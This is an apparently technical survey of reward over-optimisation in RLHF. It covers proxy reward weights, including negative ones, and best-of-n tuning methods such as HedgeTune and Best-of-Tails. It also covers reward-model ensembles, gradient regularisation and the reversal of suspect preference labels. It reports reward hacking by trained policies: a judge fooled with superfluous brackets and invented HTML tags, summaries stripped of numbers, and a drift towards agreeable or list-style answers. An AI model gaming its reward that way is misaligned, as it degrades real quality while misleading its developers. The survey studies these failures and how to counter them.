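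Wahi tilts the distribution with weights from 0 to 20. The rows below for negative weights extend that calculation and are not in Wahi's paper.

| Reward weight β | Average gold reward, proxy A | Average gold reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.003 | 0.322 |
| −5.5 | 0.027 | 0.412 |
| −2 | 0.140 | 0.364 |
| 0 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.256 |
| 6 | 0.666 | 0.187 |
| 20 | 0.398 | 0.095 |

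With proxy A, the gold reward rises to about 0.67 near β = 6, then falls as d and e come to dominate. It drops below its starting value only at a weight of about 25. With proxy B, every positive weight lowers the gold reward, and best-of-n lowers it faster. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers cuts it to 0.179.

Inverting proxy B raises the gold reward to a peak near 0.412 at β = −5.5. At more negative weights, the gold reward declines towards 0.1, the value for answer e, which has the lowest proxy score. At the peak, answer a has fallen from 50% of the policy's output to 11%. But the inverted proxy also penalises the best answer, c, which has fallen from 16% to 5%, and most of the gain comes from the mediocre answer b.

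The method also affects how much inversion can gain. Returning the lowest-scoring of four answers gives 0.499, more than any tilt. The scores of a and c are only 0.05 apart, so a tilt barely distinguishes them, whereas a ranking always puts c below a.

Inversion is the best use of proxy B as it stands, but a developer who knew why the covariance was negative could do better by correcting the error. If proxy B scored answer a correctly at 0, a weight of only +2 would give 0.540, and larger weights would approach 0.9.

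The example also shows why the covariance must be computed over answers drawn from the reference policy. Proxy B correctly ranks six of the ten possible pairs of different answers, so it would score better than chance on a benchmark that covered all pairs equally. But half of the reference policy's output is answer a, so when two answers drawn at random from that policy differ, proxy B ranks them correctly only 21% of the time.

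### A proxy that fails late needs a smaller weight

At β = 20, the covariance between proxy A's scores and the gold reward is −0.020 on the policy's answers. The weight should therefore be lower than 20, but it should not be negative, even though the proxy could easily pass for anti-aligned at that point. The best weight is near 6. Inverting the proxy from the start would be a serious mistake, since a weight of −2 cuts the gold reward to 0.140. Stiennon and colleagues' early reward model likewise needed less optimisation rather than reversal, because its predictions became anti-correlated with people's choices only under heavy optimisation.

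Whether a weight counts as negative depends on the starting policy. Tilting the β = 20 policy by −14 gives exactly the β = 6 policy, because the exponents add. A developer who has only the over-optimised model could therefore apply a negative weight to undo part of the earlier training. The total weight relative to the original reference policy would still be positive.

### One average can hide prompts with opposite signs

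Suppose half of all prompts behave as in proxy A's example and half as in proxy B's. The average covariance is +0.037, so a small positive weight raises the average gold reward. A weight of 2 raises it from 0.309 to 0.384, but the gold reward on the proxy B prompts falls to 0.256.

The average covariance would be positive even if a clear majority of prompts were harmed, because it depends on the size of each covariance as well as its sign. It is negative only when more than 78% of prompts are B-type. If 75% are B-type, a weight of 2 makes the answers to those prompts worse but still raises the overall gold reward slightly, to 0.320.

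Averaging over prompt types can also produce a curve with more than one turning point. With 75% B-type prompts, the overall gold reward peaks at about 0.323 near β = 3 and again at about 0.318 near β = −4.5, with a dip between them, although the curve for each prompt type has only one peak. A search that started on the wrong side of the dip would settle on the lower peak. Using separate weights of 2 on A-type prompts and −2 on B-type prompts gives an overall gold reward of 0.402, which is higher than with any single weight.

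Real reward models show this mixture of signs. A negative weight on every prompt would have reduced sycophancy on the 30–40% of test prompts where the reward favoured agreement, but increased it on the rest. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the score of agreeing answers only. On each prompt, λ is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common, and it is zero where the reward already favours correction. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored 0.41 higher than correcting ones, λ would be 0.41. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, among policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, because training against an unreliable one could reward answers that agree in ways the detector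 misses.

Finding the affected prompts can take far more data than testing them. Gaikwad analyses feedback that is biased on a fraction of prompts, in a direction the developer doesn't know. Suppose the fraction is 1% and comparisons on those prompts favour the better answer either 60% or 40% of the time. If the developer can recognise the affected prompts, a majority vote over 115 comparisons on them identifies the direction with at least 90% probability. But a random sample would need about 11,500 prompts to include 115 affected ones.

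## How far does weakening the reward help?

Weakening the reward helps most when the proxy is useful at first and fails only under heavy optimisation. A smaller weight, a cap on high scores or a limit on unfamiliar answers can then keep much of the early gain. When the proxy is wrong about ordinary answers from the start, the best these methods can do is return the reference policy. Most tests of these methods used language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many used a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

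### Lowering the overall strength

The usual remedy is a stronger KL penalty, which amounts to a smaller reward weight. Ackermann and colleagues measured both its benefit and its cost. They trained two small language models on grade-school maths problems, with the reward coming either from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge or from a fixed rule that checked the answer. Test accuracy changed as follows:

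| Source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |

With the judge, the larger model collapsed without the penalty and gained 18 points with it, which was still 17 points short of the result with the rule. With the rule, the penalty didn't help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. A KL penalty weakens the proxy's correct and incorrect preferences alike, so the right strength depends on how good the proxy is.

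Early stopping makes the same trade within a single training run. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked. Limiting the proxy score doesn't solve this problem either. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a method that holds the score near a preset limit, and found that the gold reward still kept changing. Choosing the strength well therefore requires some measurements of the gold reward.

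### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues designed HedgeTune to make that choice once, in advance, for methods that sample several answers and return one. It takes the sampling method and a calibration set of answers, each with a proxy score and a gold reward. The gold rewards can come from a strong language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune does not need probabilities from the model that generates the answers.

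The procedure first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, the share of answers that score no higher. Under best-of-n, the chosen answer lies at or below percentile u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ. The chosen percentile therefore has density n·u^(n−1). Let g(u) be the average gold reward of answers at percentile u. The average gold reward under best-of-n is then the integral of g(u)·n·u^(n−1), and at its peak the derivative with respect to n is zero:

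∫₀¹ g(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

HedgeTune treats n as a continuous number, solves the equation for its root numerically and rounds the result. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive only above the percentile e^(−1/n), which is 92% for n = 12. Raising n further moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it, and the root is the point where this stops increasing the expected true reward.

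Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with a gold reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises up to the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero for the top-scoring answer. For this curve the equation reduces to n² = 12 × 13, so n is about 12.5. Twelve and thirteen samples both give an average gold reward of 0.68, on a scale where the best answer gets 1. A single sample gives 0.19, and 1,000 samples give 0.03.

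For soft best-of-n, the developer fixes n, and HedgeTune finds the weight at which the covariance between percentile and gold reward within a batch of n answers, averaged over batches, is zero. This is the covariance condition for a tilted distribution, applied to percentiles. HedgeTune also handles best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce. This method runs best-of-n with n equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, so its single setting, the Poisson mean, can vary continuously. When the scores are percentiles, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same average score by at most 0.007.

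A developer should still check that the root is a maximum, because the derivative is also zero at a minimum of the gold reward, and the guarantee of a single turning point does not cover soft best-of-n. Large values of n are also hard to calibrate. At n = 100, the balance is between the top 1% of answers and the rest, but a set of 100 answers contains only about one from the top 1%.

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues introduced errors only among the top-scoring answers. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the gold reward. The proxy matched these scores up to a threshold and reversed their order above it, so the best summaries got the lowest scores in the top group. They measured how often the chosen summary's gold reward beat a random summary's by at least 10%. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n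 with the best weight did 10% better on this measure than ordinary best-of-n, starting from about n = 50. A batch of 50 has a 92% chance of containing a summary from the reversed group. The researchers knew the gold reward of every summary, so this result is closer to what an ideal weight can achieve than to what a weight chosen with a small calibration set would achieve.

The second experiment used proxies whose errors came from training. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of answers. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of these pairs, with either clean labels or 25% random label noise, and repeated each setting four times. Every proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Over-optimisation was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer pairs. Where it occurred,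 soft best-of-n with a suitable weight matched the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n, and its gold reward then stayed almost level as n grew. Its main advantage over best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore that drawing too many samples does little harm.

With some proxies, the gold reward fell as soon as n rose above 1. Khalaf and colleagues recommend n = 1 or a weight of zero for this case of immediate decline, but that is the best choice only among non-negative weights.

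### Holding down the highest scores

A smaller weight shrinks every difference in score by the same factor. If the errors are concentrated among very high scores, it makes more sense to shrink those differences most. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do this with a method called Preference As Reward. It replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

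where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The new reward is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the answer beats the reference. It lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest when the two answers have similar scores, and barely changes once the answer is far ahead. Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry score carries for each prompt.

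Suppose the reference answer scores 0, a good answer 2 and an exploit 10. The new rewards are 0.50, 0.88 and almost 1.00. With a reward weight of 10, the good answer's odds relative to an answer no better than the reference rise by a factor of 45. The exploit's odds relative to the good answer rise by a factor of only 3.3, compared with e⁸⁰ under the raw scores. If exploits start out a thousand times rarer than good answers, they remain about 300 times rarer.

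Fu and colleagues tested Preference As Reward on two language models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was at least 5 percentage points higher than that of the competing methods, which included clipping the scores, rescaling them and averaging the weights of several reward models. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowers the reward weight from 100 to 10, also improved the win rate. Preference As Reward reached a similar proxy score with a higher win rate, so the reward's shape mattered as well as its overall strength.

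The experiments also indicate that the reward model stopped being reliable once its average predicted chance of beating the reference passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only about 1.4 points. Under the methods that reshape the score, the prediction tracked the actual win rate up to that point, after which the win rate dropped suddenly.

Shaping does not change which of two answers to a prompt gets the higher reward, because σ is strictly increasing. Best-of-n would therefore pick the same answer with the shaped reward as with the raw score, and if the proxy ranks answers in the wrong order, the shaped reward does too.

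How much caution high scores deserve may vary from prompt to prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it automatically when choosing among N sampled answers. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and give each answer a weight of

[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1)),

where λ sets the overall strength and α, between 1 and 2, sets the shape. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes exp(r/λ), the exponential rule of soft best-of-n with a reward weight of 1/λ. At α = 2 it becomes 1 + r/λ, which grows only in a straight line. With λ = 0.01, an answer scoring 1 gets e⁵⁰ times the weight of an answer scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only about twice the weight under the linear one.

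The earlier example with 1% exploits shows how much this can matter. After rescaling, its mediocre answers score 0, its good answers 0.5 and its exploits 1. With λ = 0.01 and unlimited samples, the exponential rule returns almost only exploits, for an average gold reward of −1. With α = 1.5 the average is 0.85, and with α = 2 it is 0.91. No choice of λ raises the exponential rule's average above 0.69, because any weight large enough to suppress the mediocre answers also makes exploits common. However, the linear rule depends on the scores' zero point, so adding a large constant to every score would make its choice almost random.

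Best-of-Tails sets α separately for each prompt, based on how the top √N scores are spread. It estimates a number κ such that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ = 0.1, about one answer in ten billion scores within 0.1 of the maximum, while if κ = 5, 63% do. Hsu and colleagues call the second case heavy-tailed, although it is quite different from the unbounded errors in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. They then set

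α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is typically the median κ over all prompts. When high scores are plentiful, the rule is nearly linear, and when they are rare, it is nearly exponential. The argument for the second half is that a cautious rule would seldom pick out a rare excellent answer.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on two maths benchmarks, multiple-choice science questions and open-ended instructions, using policies of up to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and N from 1 to 1,024. As N grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n often began to lose gold reward, while the linear rule stopped improving early. Depending on the combination of models, Best-of-Tails beat both, matched best-of-n or settled close to the linear rule. Its estimate of κ is noisy for N below 50.

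Unlike HedgeTune, Best-of-Tails sets α without gold rewards, which limits what it can detect. Two proxies with the same spread of scores get the same α, even if one ranks answers correctly and the other ranks them backwards. On a prompt where high scores are rare, the method leans towards the exponential rule whether the rare answers are excellent or merely exploit the proxy.

### Discounting scores on which reward models disagree

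Another way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a large early test of this at Google, in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from different random starting points and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 answers was best.

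An ensemble combines the scores of several such models, for example by taking their mean, median or minimum. A more cautious version subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which penalises disagreement. If five models score one answer 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and another 8, 8, 1, 1, 1, the second has the higher mean, 3.8 against 3. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the second answer's score to 0.4 and leaves the first at 3. Medians and minimums make sense only if the models share a zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

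One experiment on Reddit summaries used ensembles of five reward models to choose the best of several samples, and a larger reward model compared the choices with the reference policy's summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining. The method of combining scores mattered little, and the plain mean usually did about as well as any other.

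Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the reward models in an ensemble share errors. When they trained a dialogue assistant against an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. When they trained a summarizer for quality, its summaries doubled in length. When they trained one for factual accuracy, its summaries became short and dropped their numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. In each case, all the models in the ensemble rewarded the change. A penalty for disagreement does not catch such shared errors, because a bad answer that five models all score 8 gets no penalty.

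Later comparisons had similar results. Dai and colleagues tried two ways of combining four reward models and found that over-optimisation persisted. In a language-model test by Liu, Sun and Zheng, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. Ensembles are also poorly suited to detecting a proxy that is wrong from the start, because reward models trained on the same biased labels tend to learn the same bias and so give similar scores.

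### Staying near answers the proxy can judge

If shared errors grow as answers become less familiar, it may help to train the policy to avoid unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty does this only roughly, because it measures distance from the reference policy, not from the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues measure familiarity with that data directly. They train one model both to give the reward and to predict the next token in the reward model's training answers. They call a token chosen by the policy unsupported if the model's prediction rules it out. During reinforcement learning, their method assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves other tokens' value estimates unchanged.

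They tested the idea with a 7-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the policy's answers contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones. Unsupported tokens became more common as over-optimisation set in during ordinary training, but stayed rare with the new method. The new method's gold reward also kept rising past the KL divergence at which training with a KL penalty peaked, and ended higher than with the KL penalty, the ensembles or the limit on the proxy score.

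The proxy's 58.10% accuracy on unfamiliar answers is still better than chance. It had become much less informative, but its ranking had not reversed overall, which supports giving those answers a smaller weight rather than a negative one. The method also assumes that the reward model is right about familiar answers. It would not remove a preference for jargon learned from answers full of jargon, because the jargon tokens are well supported in the training data.

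Gradient regularisation looks for a different warning sign. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. In their maths runs without regularisation, the policy fooled the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. True quality should rarely depend so much on such details. Their method therefore maximises

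E_π[r] − γ·‖∇E_π[r]‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and γ sets the strength. The second term steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely affect its score. Their proof that flatness goes with accuracy assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, so the case for language models is mostly empirical.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, gradient regularisation raised the larger policy's accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty. With the fixed rule, the policy reached 75.7% under gradient regularisation, which did not lower accuracy as the KL penalty had. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with gradient regularisation beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% under a KL penalty and 44.2% with no regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues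 tuned the strength of each method separately in that test. They also warn that the method may favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong, and that the gradient would then not reveal the error. A broad preference for harmful advice could be such an error.

The same research includes evidence that results depend on more than the reward weight. A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy partway through training, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. Since exponents add, i rounds with a weight of β should give the same tilted distribution as one round with a weight of iβ. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets wrote summaries that beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the best fixed penalty. Resets made no real difference for one of the other three models tested. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the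 gains to flatter solutions found during training.

Liu, Sun and Zheng take the most explicitly cautious approach. They assume the developer knows only the correlation ρ between the proxy and the gold reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they train the policy to maximise the lowest gold reward consistent with that correlation. This is the lower bound on the gold gain given earlier, ρδ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − δ²). The first term rewards a higher proxy score, and the second penalises distance from the reference policy. The penalty's weight relative to the first term is √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which is about 0.5 when ρ = 0.9, 2.3 when ρ = 0.4 and 10 when ρ = 0.1.

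For one family of policies the second term vanishes. Let r̂ be the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean under p, and let π = p·(1 + t·r̂). Then

E_π[g] = E_p[g] + t·E_p[r̂·g],

so the gold reward changes by exactly ρt of its standard deviations, whatever the proxy's errors look like. This is a linear rule like the one in Best-of-Tails. Its reach is limited, because 1 + t·r̂ must not be negative for any answer. If the lowest score is 2 standard deviations below the mean, t can be at most 0.5, and a correlation of 0.4 then guarantees a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. Any larger gain means relying on more than the correlation.

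In four simulated tasks and one language-model task, Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which trains on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². Liu, Sun and Zheng's method had the best worst-case reward, as expected given that it optimises for this, and its true reward remained competitive. Its weak point is the correlation, which nobody can compute without gold rewards. The researchers instead tried several values, all positive, and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the language-model task.

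### The information lost at zero

None of these methods uses a low score as evidence that an answer is good. If the proxy is reliably wrong, their safest result is therefore the reference policy, which uses none of the proxy's information about quality.

Best-of-2 draws two answers from the reference policy and returns the one the proxy scores higher. The average gold reward across the higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers is the reference policy's average, so if returning the higher-scoring answer causes a loss, returning the lower-scoring one would produce an equal gain. For proxy B in Wahi's example, choosing the higher-scoring answer cuts the gold reward from 0.309 to 0.179, and choosing the lower-scoring one raises it to 0.438.

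The same holds for the proxies in Khalaf and colleagues' second experiment that lowered the gold reward as soon as n rose above 1. At n = 2, picking the answer the proxy scored lower would have raised the gold reward on average by as much as picking the higher-scoring one reduced it, apart from ties. Khalaf and colleagues did not try this, although the scores in HedgeTune's calibration set can show whether it would help.

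The mathematics of robust optimisation also allows negative weights. Reversing the sign of a proxy's scores changes a correlation of −0.4 to +0.4, and the worst-case guarantee then applies unchanged. In the linear family, the gain is positive when ρ and t are both negative. If ρ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected gain from any t is zero, and a weight of zero at least avoids the drift.

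## What happened when a reward, or its training labels, was reversed?

Researchers have rarely given a reward a negative weight on purpose. In the clearest test, a negative weight raised accuracy once an artificial proxy was wrong more often than random guessing. Reversing suspect preference labels is more common and has improved both reward models and language models. However, most comparisons don't separate the benefit of reversing bad labels from the benefit of no longer trusting them. Other experiments rewarded wrong answers, and some models' test scores still rose, so a higher score after training is weak evidence that the reward had the right sign.

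### A weight for the reference policy too

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino ran the clearest test. They let β be negative and added a second setting, α, for the reference policy. Their tempered and tilted policy is

π ∝ p^α · exp(βr).

At α = 1 this is the ordinary tilted distribution. A larger α exaggerates the differences between the reference policy's probabilities, and as α grows without limit, the policy comes closer to always giving the reference policy's most likely answer. At α = 0 all possible answers start out equally likely, and a negative α favours answers the reference policy considers unlikely. If the reference policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and β is zero, the first answer's probability is 84% at α = 2, 50% at α = 0 and 30% at α = −1.

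The same policy is the exact solution of a slightly different maximisation problem:

β·E_π[r] + (α − 1)·E_π[log p] − KL(π‖p).

The log-probability of an answer under p acts as a second reward. Statisticians call this combination of models a logarithmic opinion pool and usually require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Wang and colleagues drop both requirements, so the combination can be more confident than either model alone, or can use one of them in reverse by giving it a negative weight.

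The extra setting makes the test of a negative β fairer. A developer who distrusts a proxy could sample from p instead, but always giving p's most likely answer may be better, so a negative weight has to beat that option too.

To choose the weights, the developer draws n answers to each of k calibration prompts from the reference policy and obtains a gold reward for each answer. Both weights start at 1. Answer j to prompt i then gets a share

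π_ij ∝ exp((α − 1)·log p_ij + β·r_ij),

where the exponent has α − 1 instead of α because the answers already come from p. The estimated gold reward is the sum of π_ij·g_ij over the answers to each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The algorithm adjusts α and β by small steps that raise this estimate.

The slope of the estimate with respect to β is the covariance between proxy score and gold reward within each prompt, averaged over the prompts, which is the covariance identity applied to a sample. The developer doesn't need to choose the sign in advance, because β keeps falling as long as a lower value improves the estimate. If the proxy is wrong about every two-option calibration question, β may never settle, because each further reduction improves the estimate slightly. The algorithm can include a penalty on large weights to prevent this.

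### The ScienceQA test

ScienceQA contains multiple-choice science questions with two to five options. Wang and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also accepts images, as the reference policy and limited its answers to a single letter. There were so few possible answers that they could calculate the tempered and tilted policy exactly. The gold reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

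The proxy was synthetic. It rewarded the correct option on a chosen share of the questions and an incorrect one on the rest, so the researchers could make it as accurate or inaccurate as they liked. They fitted α and β on 200 questions and tested the result on the other 4,041. Three simple policies served as baselines:

| Policy | Weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the reference policy | α = 1, β = 0 | 63.4% |
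| Give its most likely answer | α → ∞, β = 0 | 66.1% |
| Follow the proxy alone | α = 0, β → ∞ | Same as the proxy's accuracy |

When the proxy was very accurate, the fitted α was close to zero, because following the proxy was enough. At middling accuracies, α was larger, and the combined policy generally did better than either model alone. As the proxy got worse, β shrank, reaching zero at about 40% accuracy. Below that point, β was negative, and the policy's accuracy began to rise again. Versions restricted to β ≥ 0 only fell back to the baselines. One of these versions also fixed α at 1, which Wang and colleagues describe as essentially HedgeTune, and its β was zero whenever the proxy's accuracy was 40% or less.

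The negative weight also helped when α stayed at 1, so the gain did not depend on adjusting the reference policy. Two other models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, gave similar results. (The same paper's mathematics experiment also produced some negative weights, but with real language models in place of a deliberately faulty proxy.)

Following a proxy with 50% accuracy alone would lower accuracy by 13 points compared with this reference policy, yet the best weight on the proxy was still positive. Being worse than the policy is therefore no reason to reverse a proxy, since it can still add information that the policy lacks.

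The researchers made the proxy's errors random and equally common in the calibration and test questions. A real reward model's errors depend on the question and the style of the answer. The experiment confirms that calibration can find a negative weight when one is right, but it doesn't show how often real reward models need one.

### Why the sign changed near 40%

Suppose a question has K possible answers and the proxy names one of them, giving it a score of 1 and the others 0. The proxy is right with probability a, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the K − 1 incorrect answers. If answer y is correct, the proxy names it with probability a. If another answer is correct, the proxy names y with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1). By Bayes' rule, being named should multiply y's odds against any other answer by the ratio of these two probabilities. A tilt multiplies the odds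 by e^β, so the right weight is

β = ln[a(K − 1)/(1 − a)].

This weight is the best one in the sense that, if the reference policy's probabilities are accurate and the proxy's errors are independent of the reference policy's, the tilted distribution gives each answer exactly its probability of being correct, so the most likely answer is the best choice. A policy that samples its answers, however, would be right more often if α and β were both multiplied by the same large number, which leaves the most likely answer unchanged.

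The weight is zero when a = 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess. Right answers score a on average and wrong ones score (1 − a)/(K − 1). Neither average depends on the reference policy's accuracy, so the crossing point doesn't either.

| Number of answers K | Random guess | Weight if a = 0.1 | Weight if a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 25% | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | +1.8 |
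| 1,000 | 0.1% | +4.7 | +6.5 |

A proxy that is right only 10% of the time should therefore get a negative weight when there are four possible answers and a strongly positive weight when there are a thousand. On ScienceQA, the fitted weight changed sign when the proxy was right about 40% of the time, which is also the accuracy of random guessing.

That crossing point is an average over questions with different numbers of options. At 40% accuracy, the formula gives −0.4 for two-option questions and +0.7 for four-option questions, so a single weight near zero discards useful information about both. Fitting a separate weight for each number of options would probably have improved the result, as separate weights did for Wahi's two types of prompt.

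A negative weight also helps less as the number of options, K, grows. Suppose a proxy is right 10% of the time. With two options, choosing the other answer is right 90% of the time. With four, guessing among the other three is right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among all four. With a thousand, even a proxy that is always wrong rules out only one answer.

For two options the formula becomes ln[a/(1 − a)], the log-odds that the proxy is right. This is an old result in voting theory. When independent voters choose between two options, the group is most likely to be right if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's log-odds of being right. A voter who is right 10% of the time gets the negative of the weight given to one who is right 90% of the time, and a voter who tosses a coin gets zero weight.

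### Reversing the labels of suspect pairs

A preference label picks one of two answers, so a label that is more likely wrong than right is worth reversing. Finding such labels is hard without paying people to judge every pair again.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used reward models to look for incorrect preference labels. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, changing only the order of the data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one of these pairs, the chosen reply to a question about studying for a test was "That's a tough one", and the rejected reply gave advice. The models scored the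 advice 5.86 points higher on average.

The researchers then had GPT-4 label a held-out set and compared its choices with the original labels. They agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest leads, 54.4% of the pairs with leads near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative leads. If we treat GPT-4's choices as correct, the log-odds rule gives the original labels in these three groups weights of +3.1, +0.2 and −1.6. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but the difference between the groups is too large for that to matter much.

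Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data, sorted by average lead. The two tenths with the lowest leads produced reward models that did worse than chance on held-out comparisons. The next two produced models with about 50% accuracy, and the rest produced useful ones. When the researchers reversed the labels in the lowest two tenths and trained again, the new models were much more accurate, so those pairs contained usable information that would have been lost by deleting them.

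Reversing or softening labels also helped the language models, which the researchers trained by PPO without a KL penalty. Training was more stable, and GPT-4 judged the results clearly less harmful than those of ordinary reward modelling, but helpfulness improved less. Softening a label trains the reward model towards a less certain preference, which is closer to lowering a weight than to reversing it. Since softening helped too, these tests don't show that full reversal is necessary.

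*RLTHF* adds a direct comparison. Its researchers trained one reward model on all the human labels and reversed those it contradicted, which gave the 25% and 20% rates of disagreement reported earlier. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation on each version of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before preference training:

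| Dataset | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 59.4% | 60.2% |

The test sets had about 4,000 examples, so the gain of 4.7 points on HH-RLHF is probably real, while the gain of 0.8 points on summaries could easily be chance. The results include no comparison with a model trained without the suspect pairs, so part of the gain may have come from removing bad labels instead of reversing them.

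The main method in *RLTHF* reverses labels more selectively. It trains a reward model on labels from a language model, then automatically reverses only the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People check some of the less extreme cases, where the evidence for reversal is weaker.

All these methods assume that most labels are right and that the reward model has learned the majority's pattern correctly. A sincere minority preference therefore looks the same as a mistake. If three quarters of raters like long answers and one quarter like short ones, the reward model will contradict the second group, and reversing their labels will make the preference for length look unanimous. The risk is greater with HH-RLHF because it combines helpfulness with harmlessness, and a label that is right by one standard may be wrong by the other.

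### A separate weight for each comparison

Reversing a label is an all-or-nothing decision. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, make it gradual. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1, the probability that the label reports the true preference instead of its opposite. If the language model being trained currently gives the reported preference a probability of P, the probability of seeing that label is

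wP + (1 − w)(1 − P).

This is the formula for random labelling mistakes from earlier, with an error rate of 1 − w that can differ from pair to pair. Differentiating its logarithm shows how hard the comparison pushes the model towards the reported preference:

(2w − 1)·P(1 − P) / [wP + (1 − w)(1 − P)].

Suppose the model contradicts a label, giving the reported preference a probability of only 0.2:

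| Reliability w | Push towards the reported preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 |
| 0.75 | +0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.12 |
| 0 | −0.20 |

At w = 1 this is ordinary direct preference optimisation, where the labels that differ most from the model's own ranking produce the largest updates. At w = 0.5 the comparison has no effect. Below 0.5 the update changes sign, so training raises the probability of the answer that the rater rejected. The reversed update is also smaller than the original one, because the model's ranking already matches the reversed label.

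RW-DPO estimates each label's reliability, w, during training. It begins with ordinary direct preference optimisation because the labels could otherwise be interpreted equally well in reverse. It then measures how strongly the model's preferences disagree with each label, relative to the typical spread across the data. If the disagreement passes a threshold, w falls below 1, and training continues with the new weights. A penalty on −log w keeps w at exactly 1 for labels that match the model's preferences or differ from them only mildly. The penalty stops growing once w is small enough, so it remains finite at w = 0, and some labels can be completely reversed.

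A single label often contains too little information to tell whether it was reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be correct or reversed, even someone who knew the two answers' true scores would misjudge which it was with probability at least 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the gap between the scores. This minimum is 27% for a gap of 1 point and 5% for a gap of 3 points. Reversed labels are therefore mostly undetectable unless the two answers' scores clearly differ.

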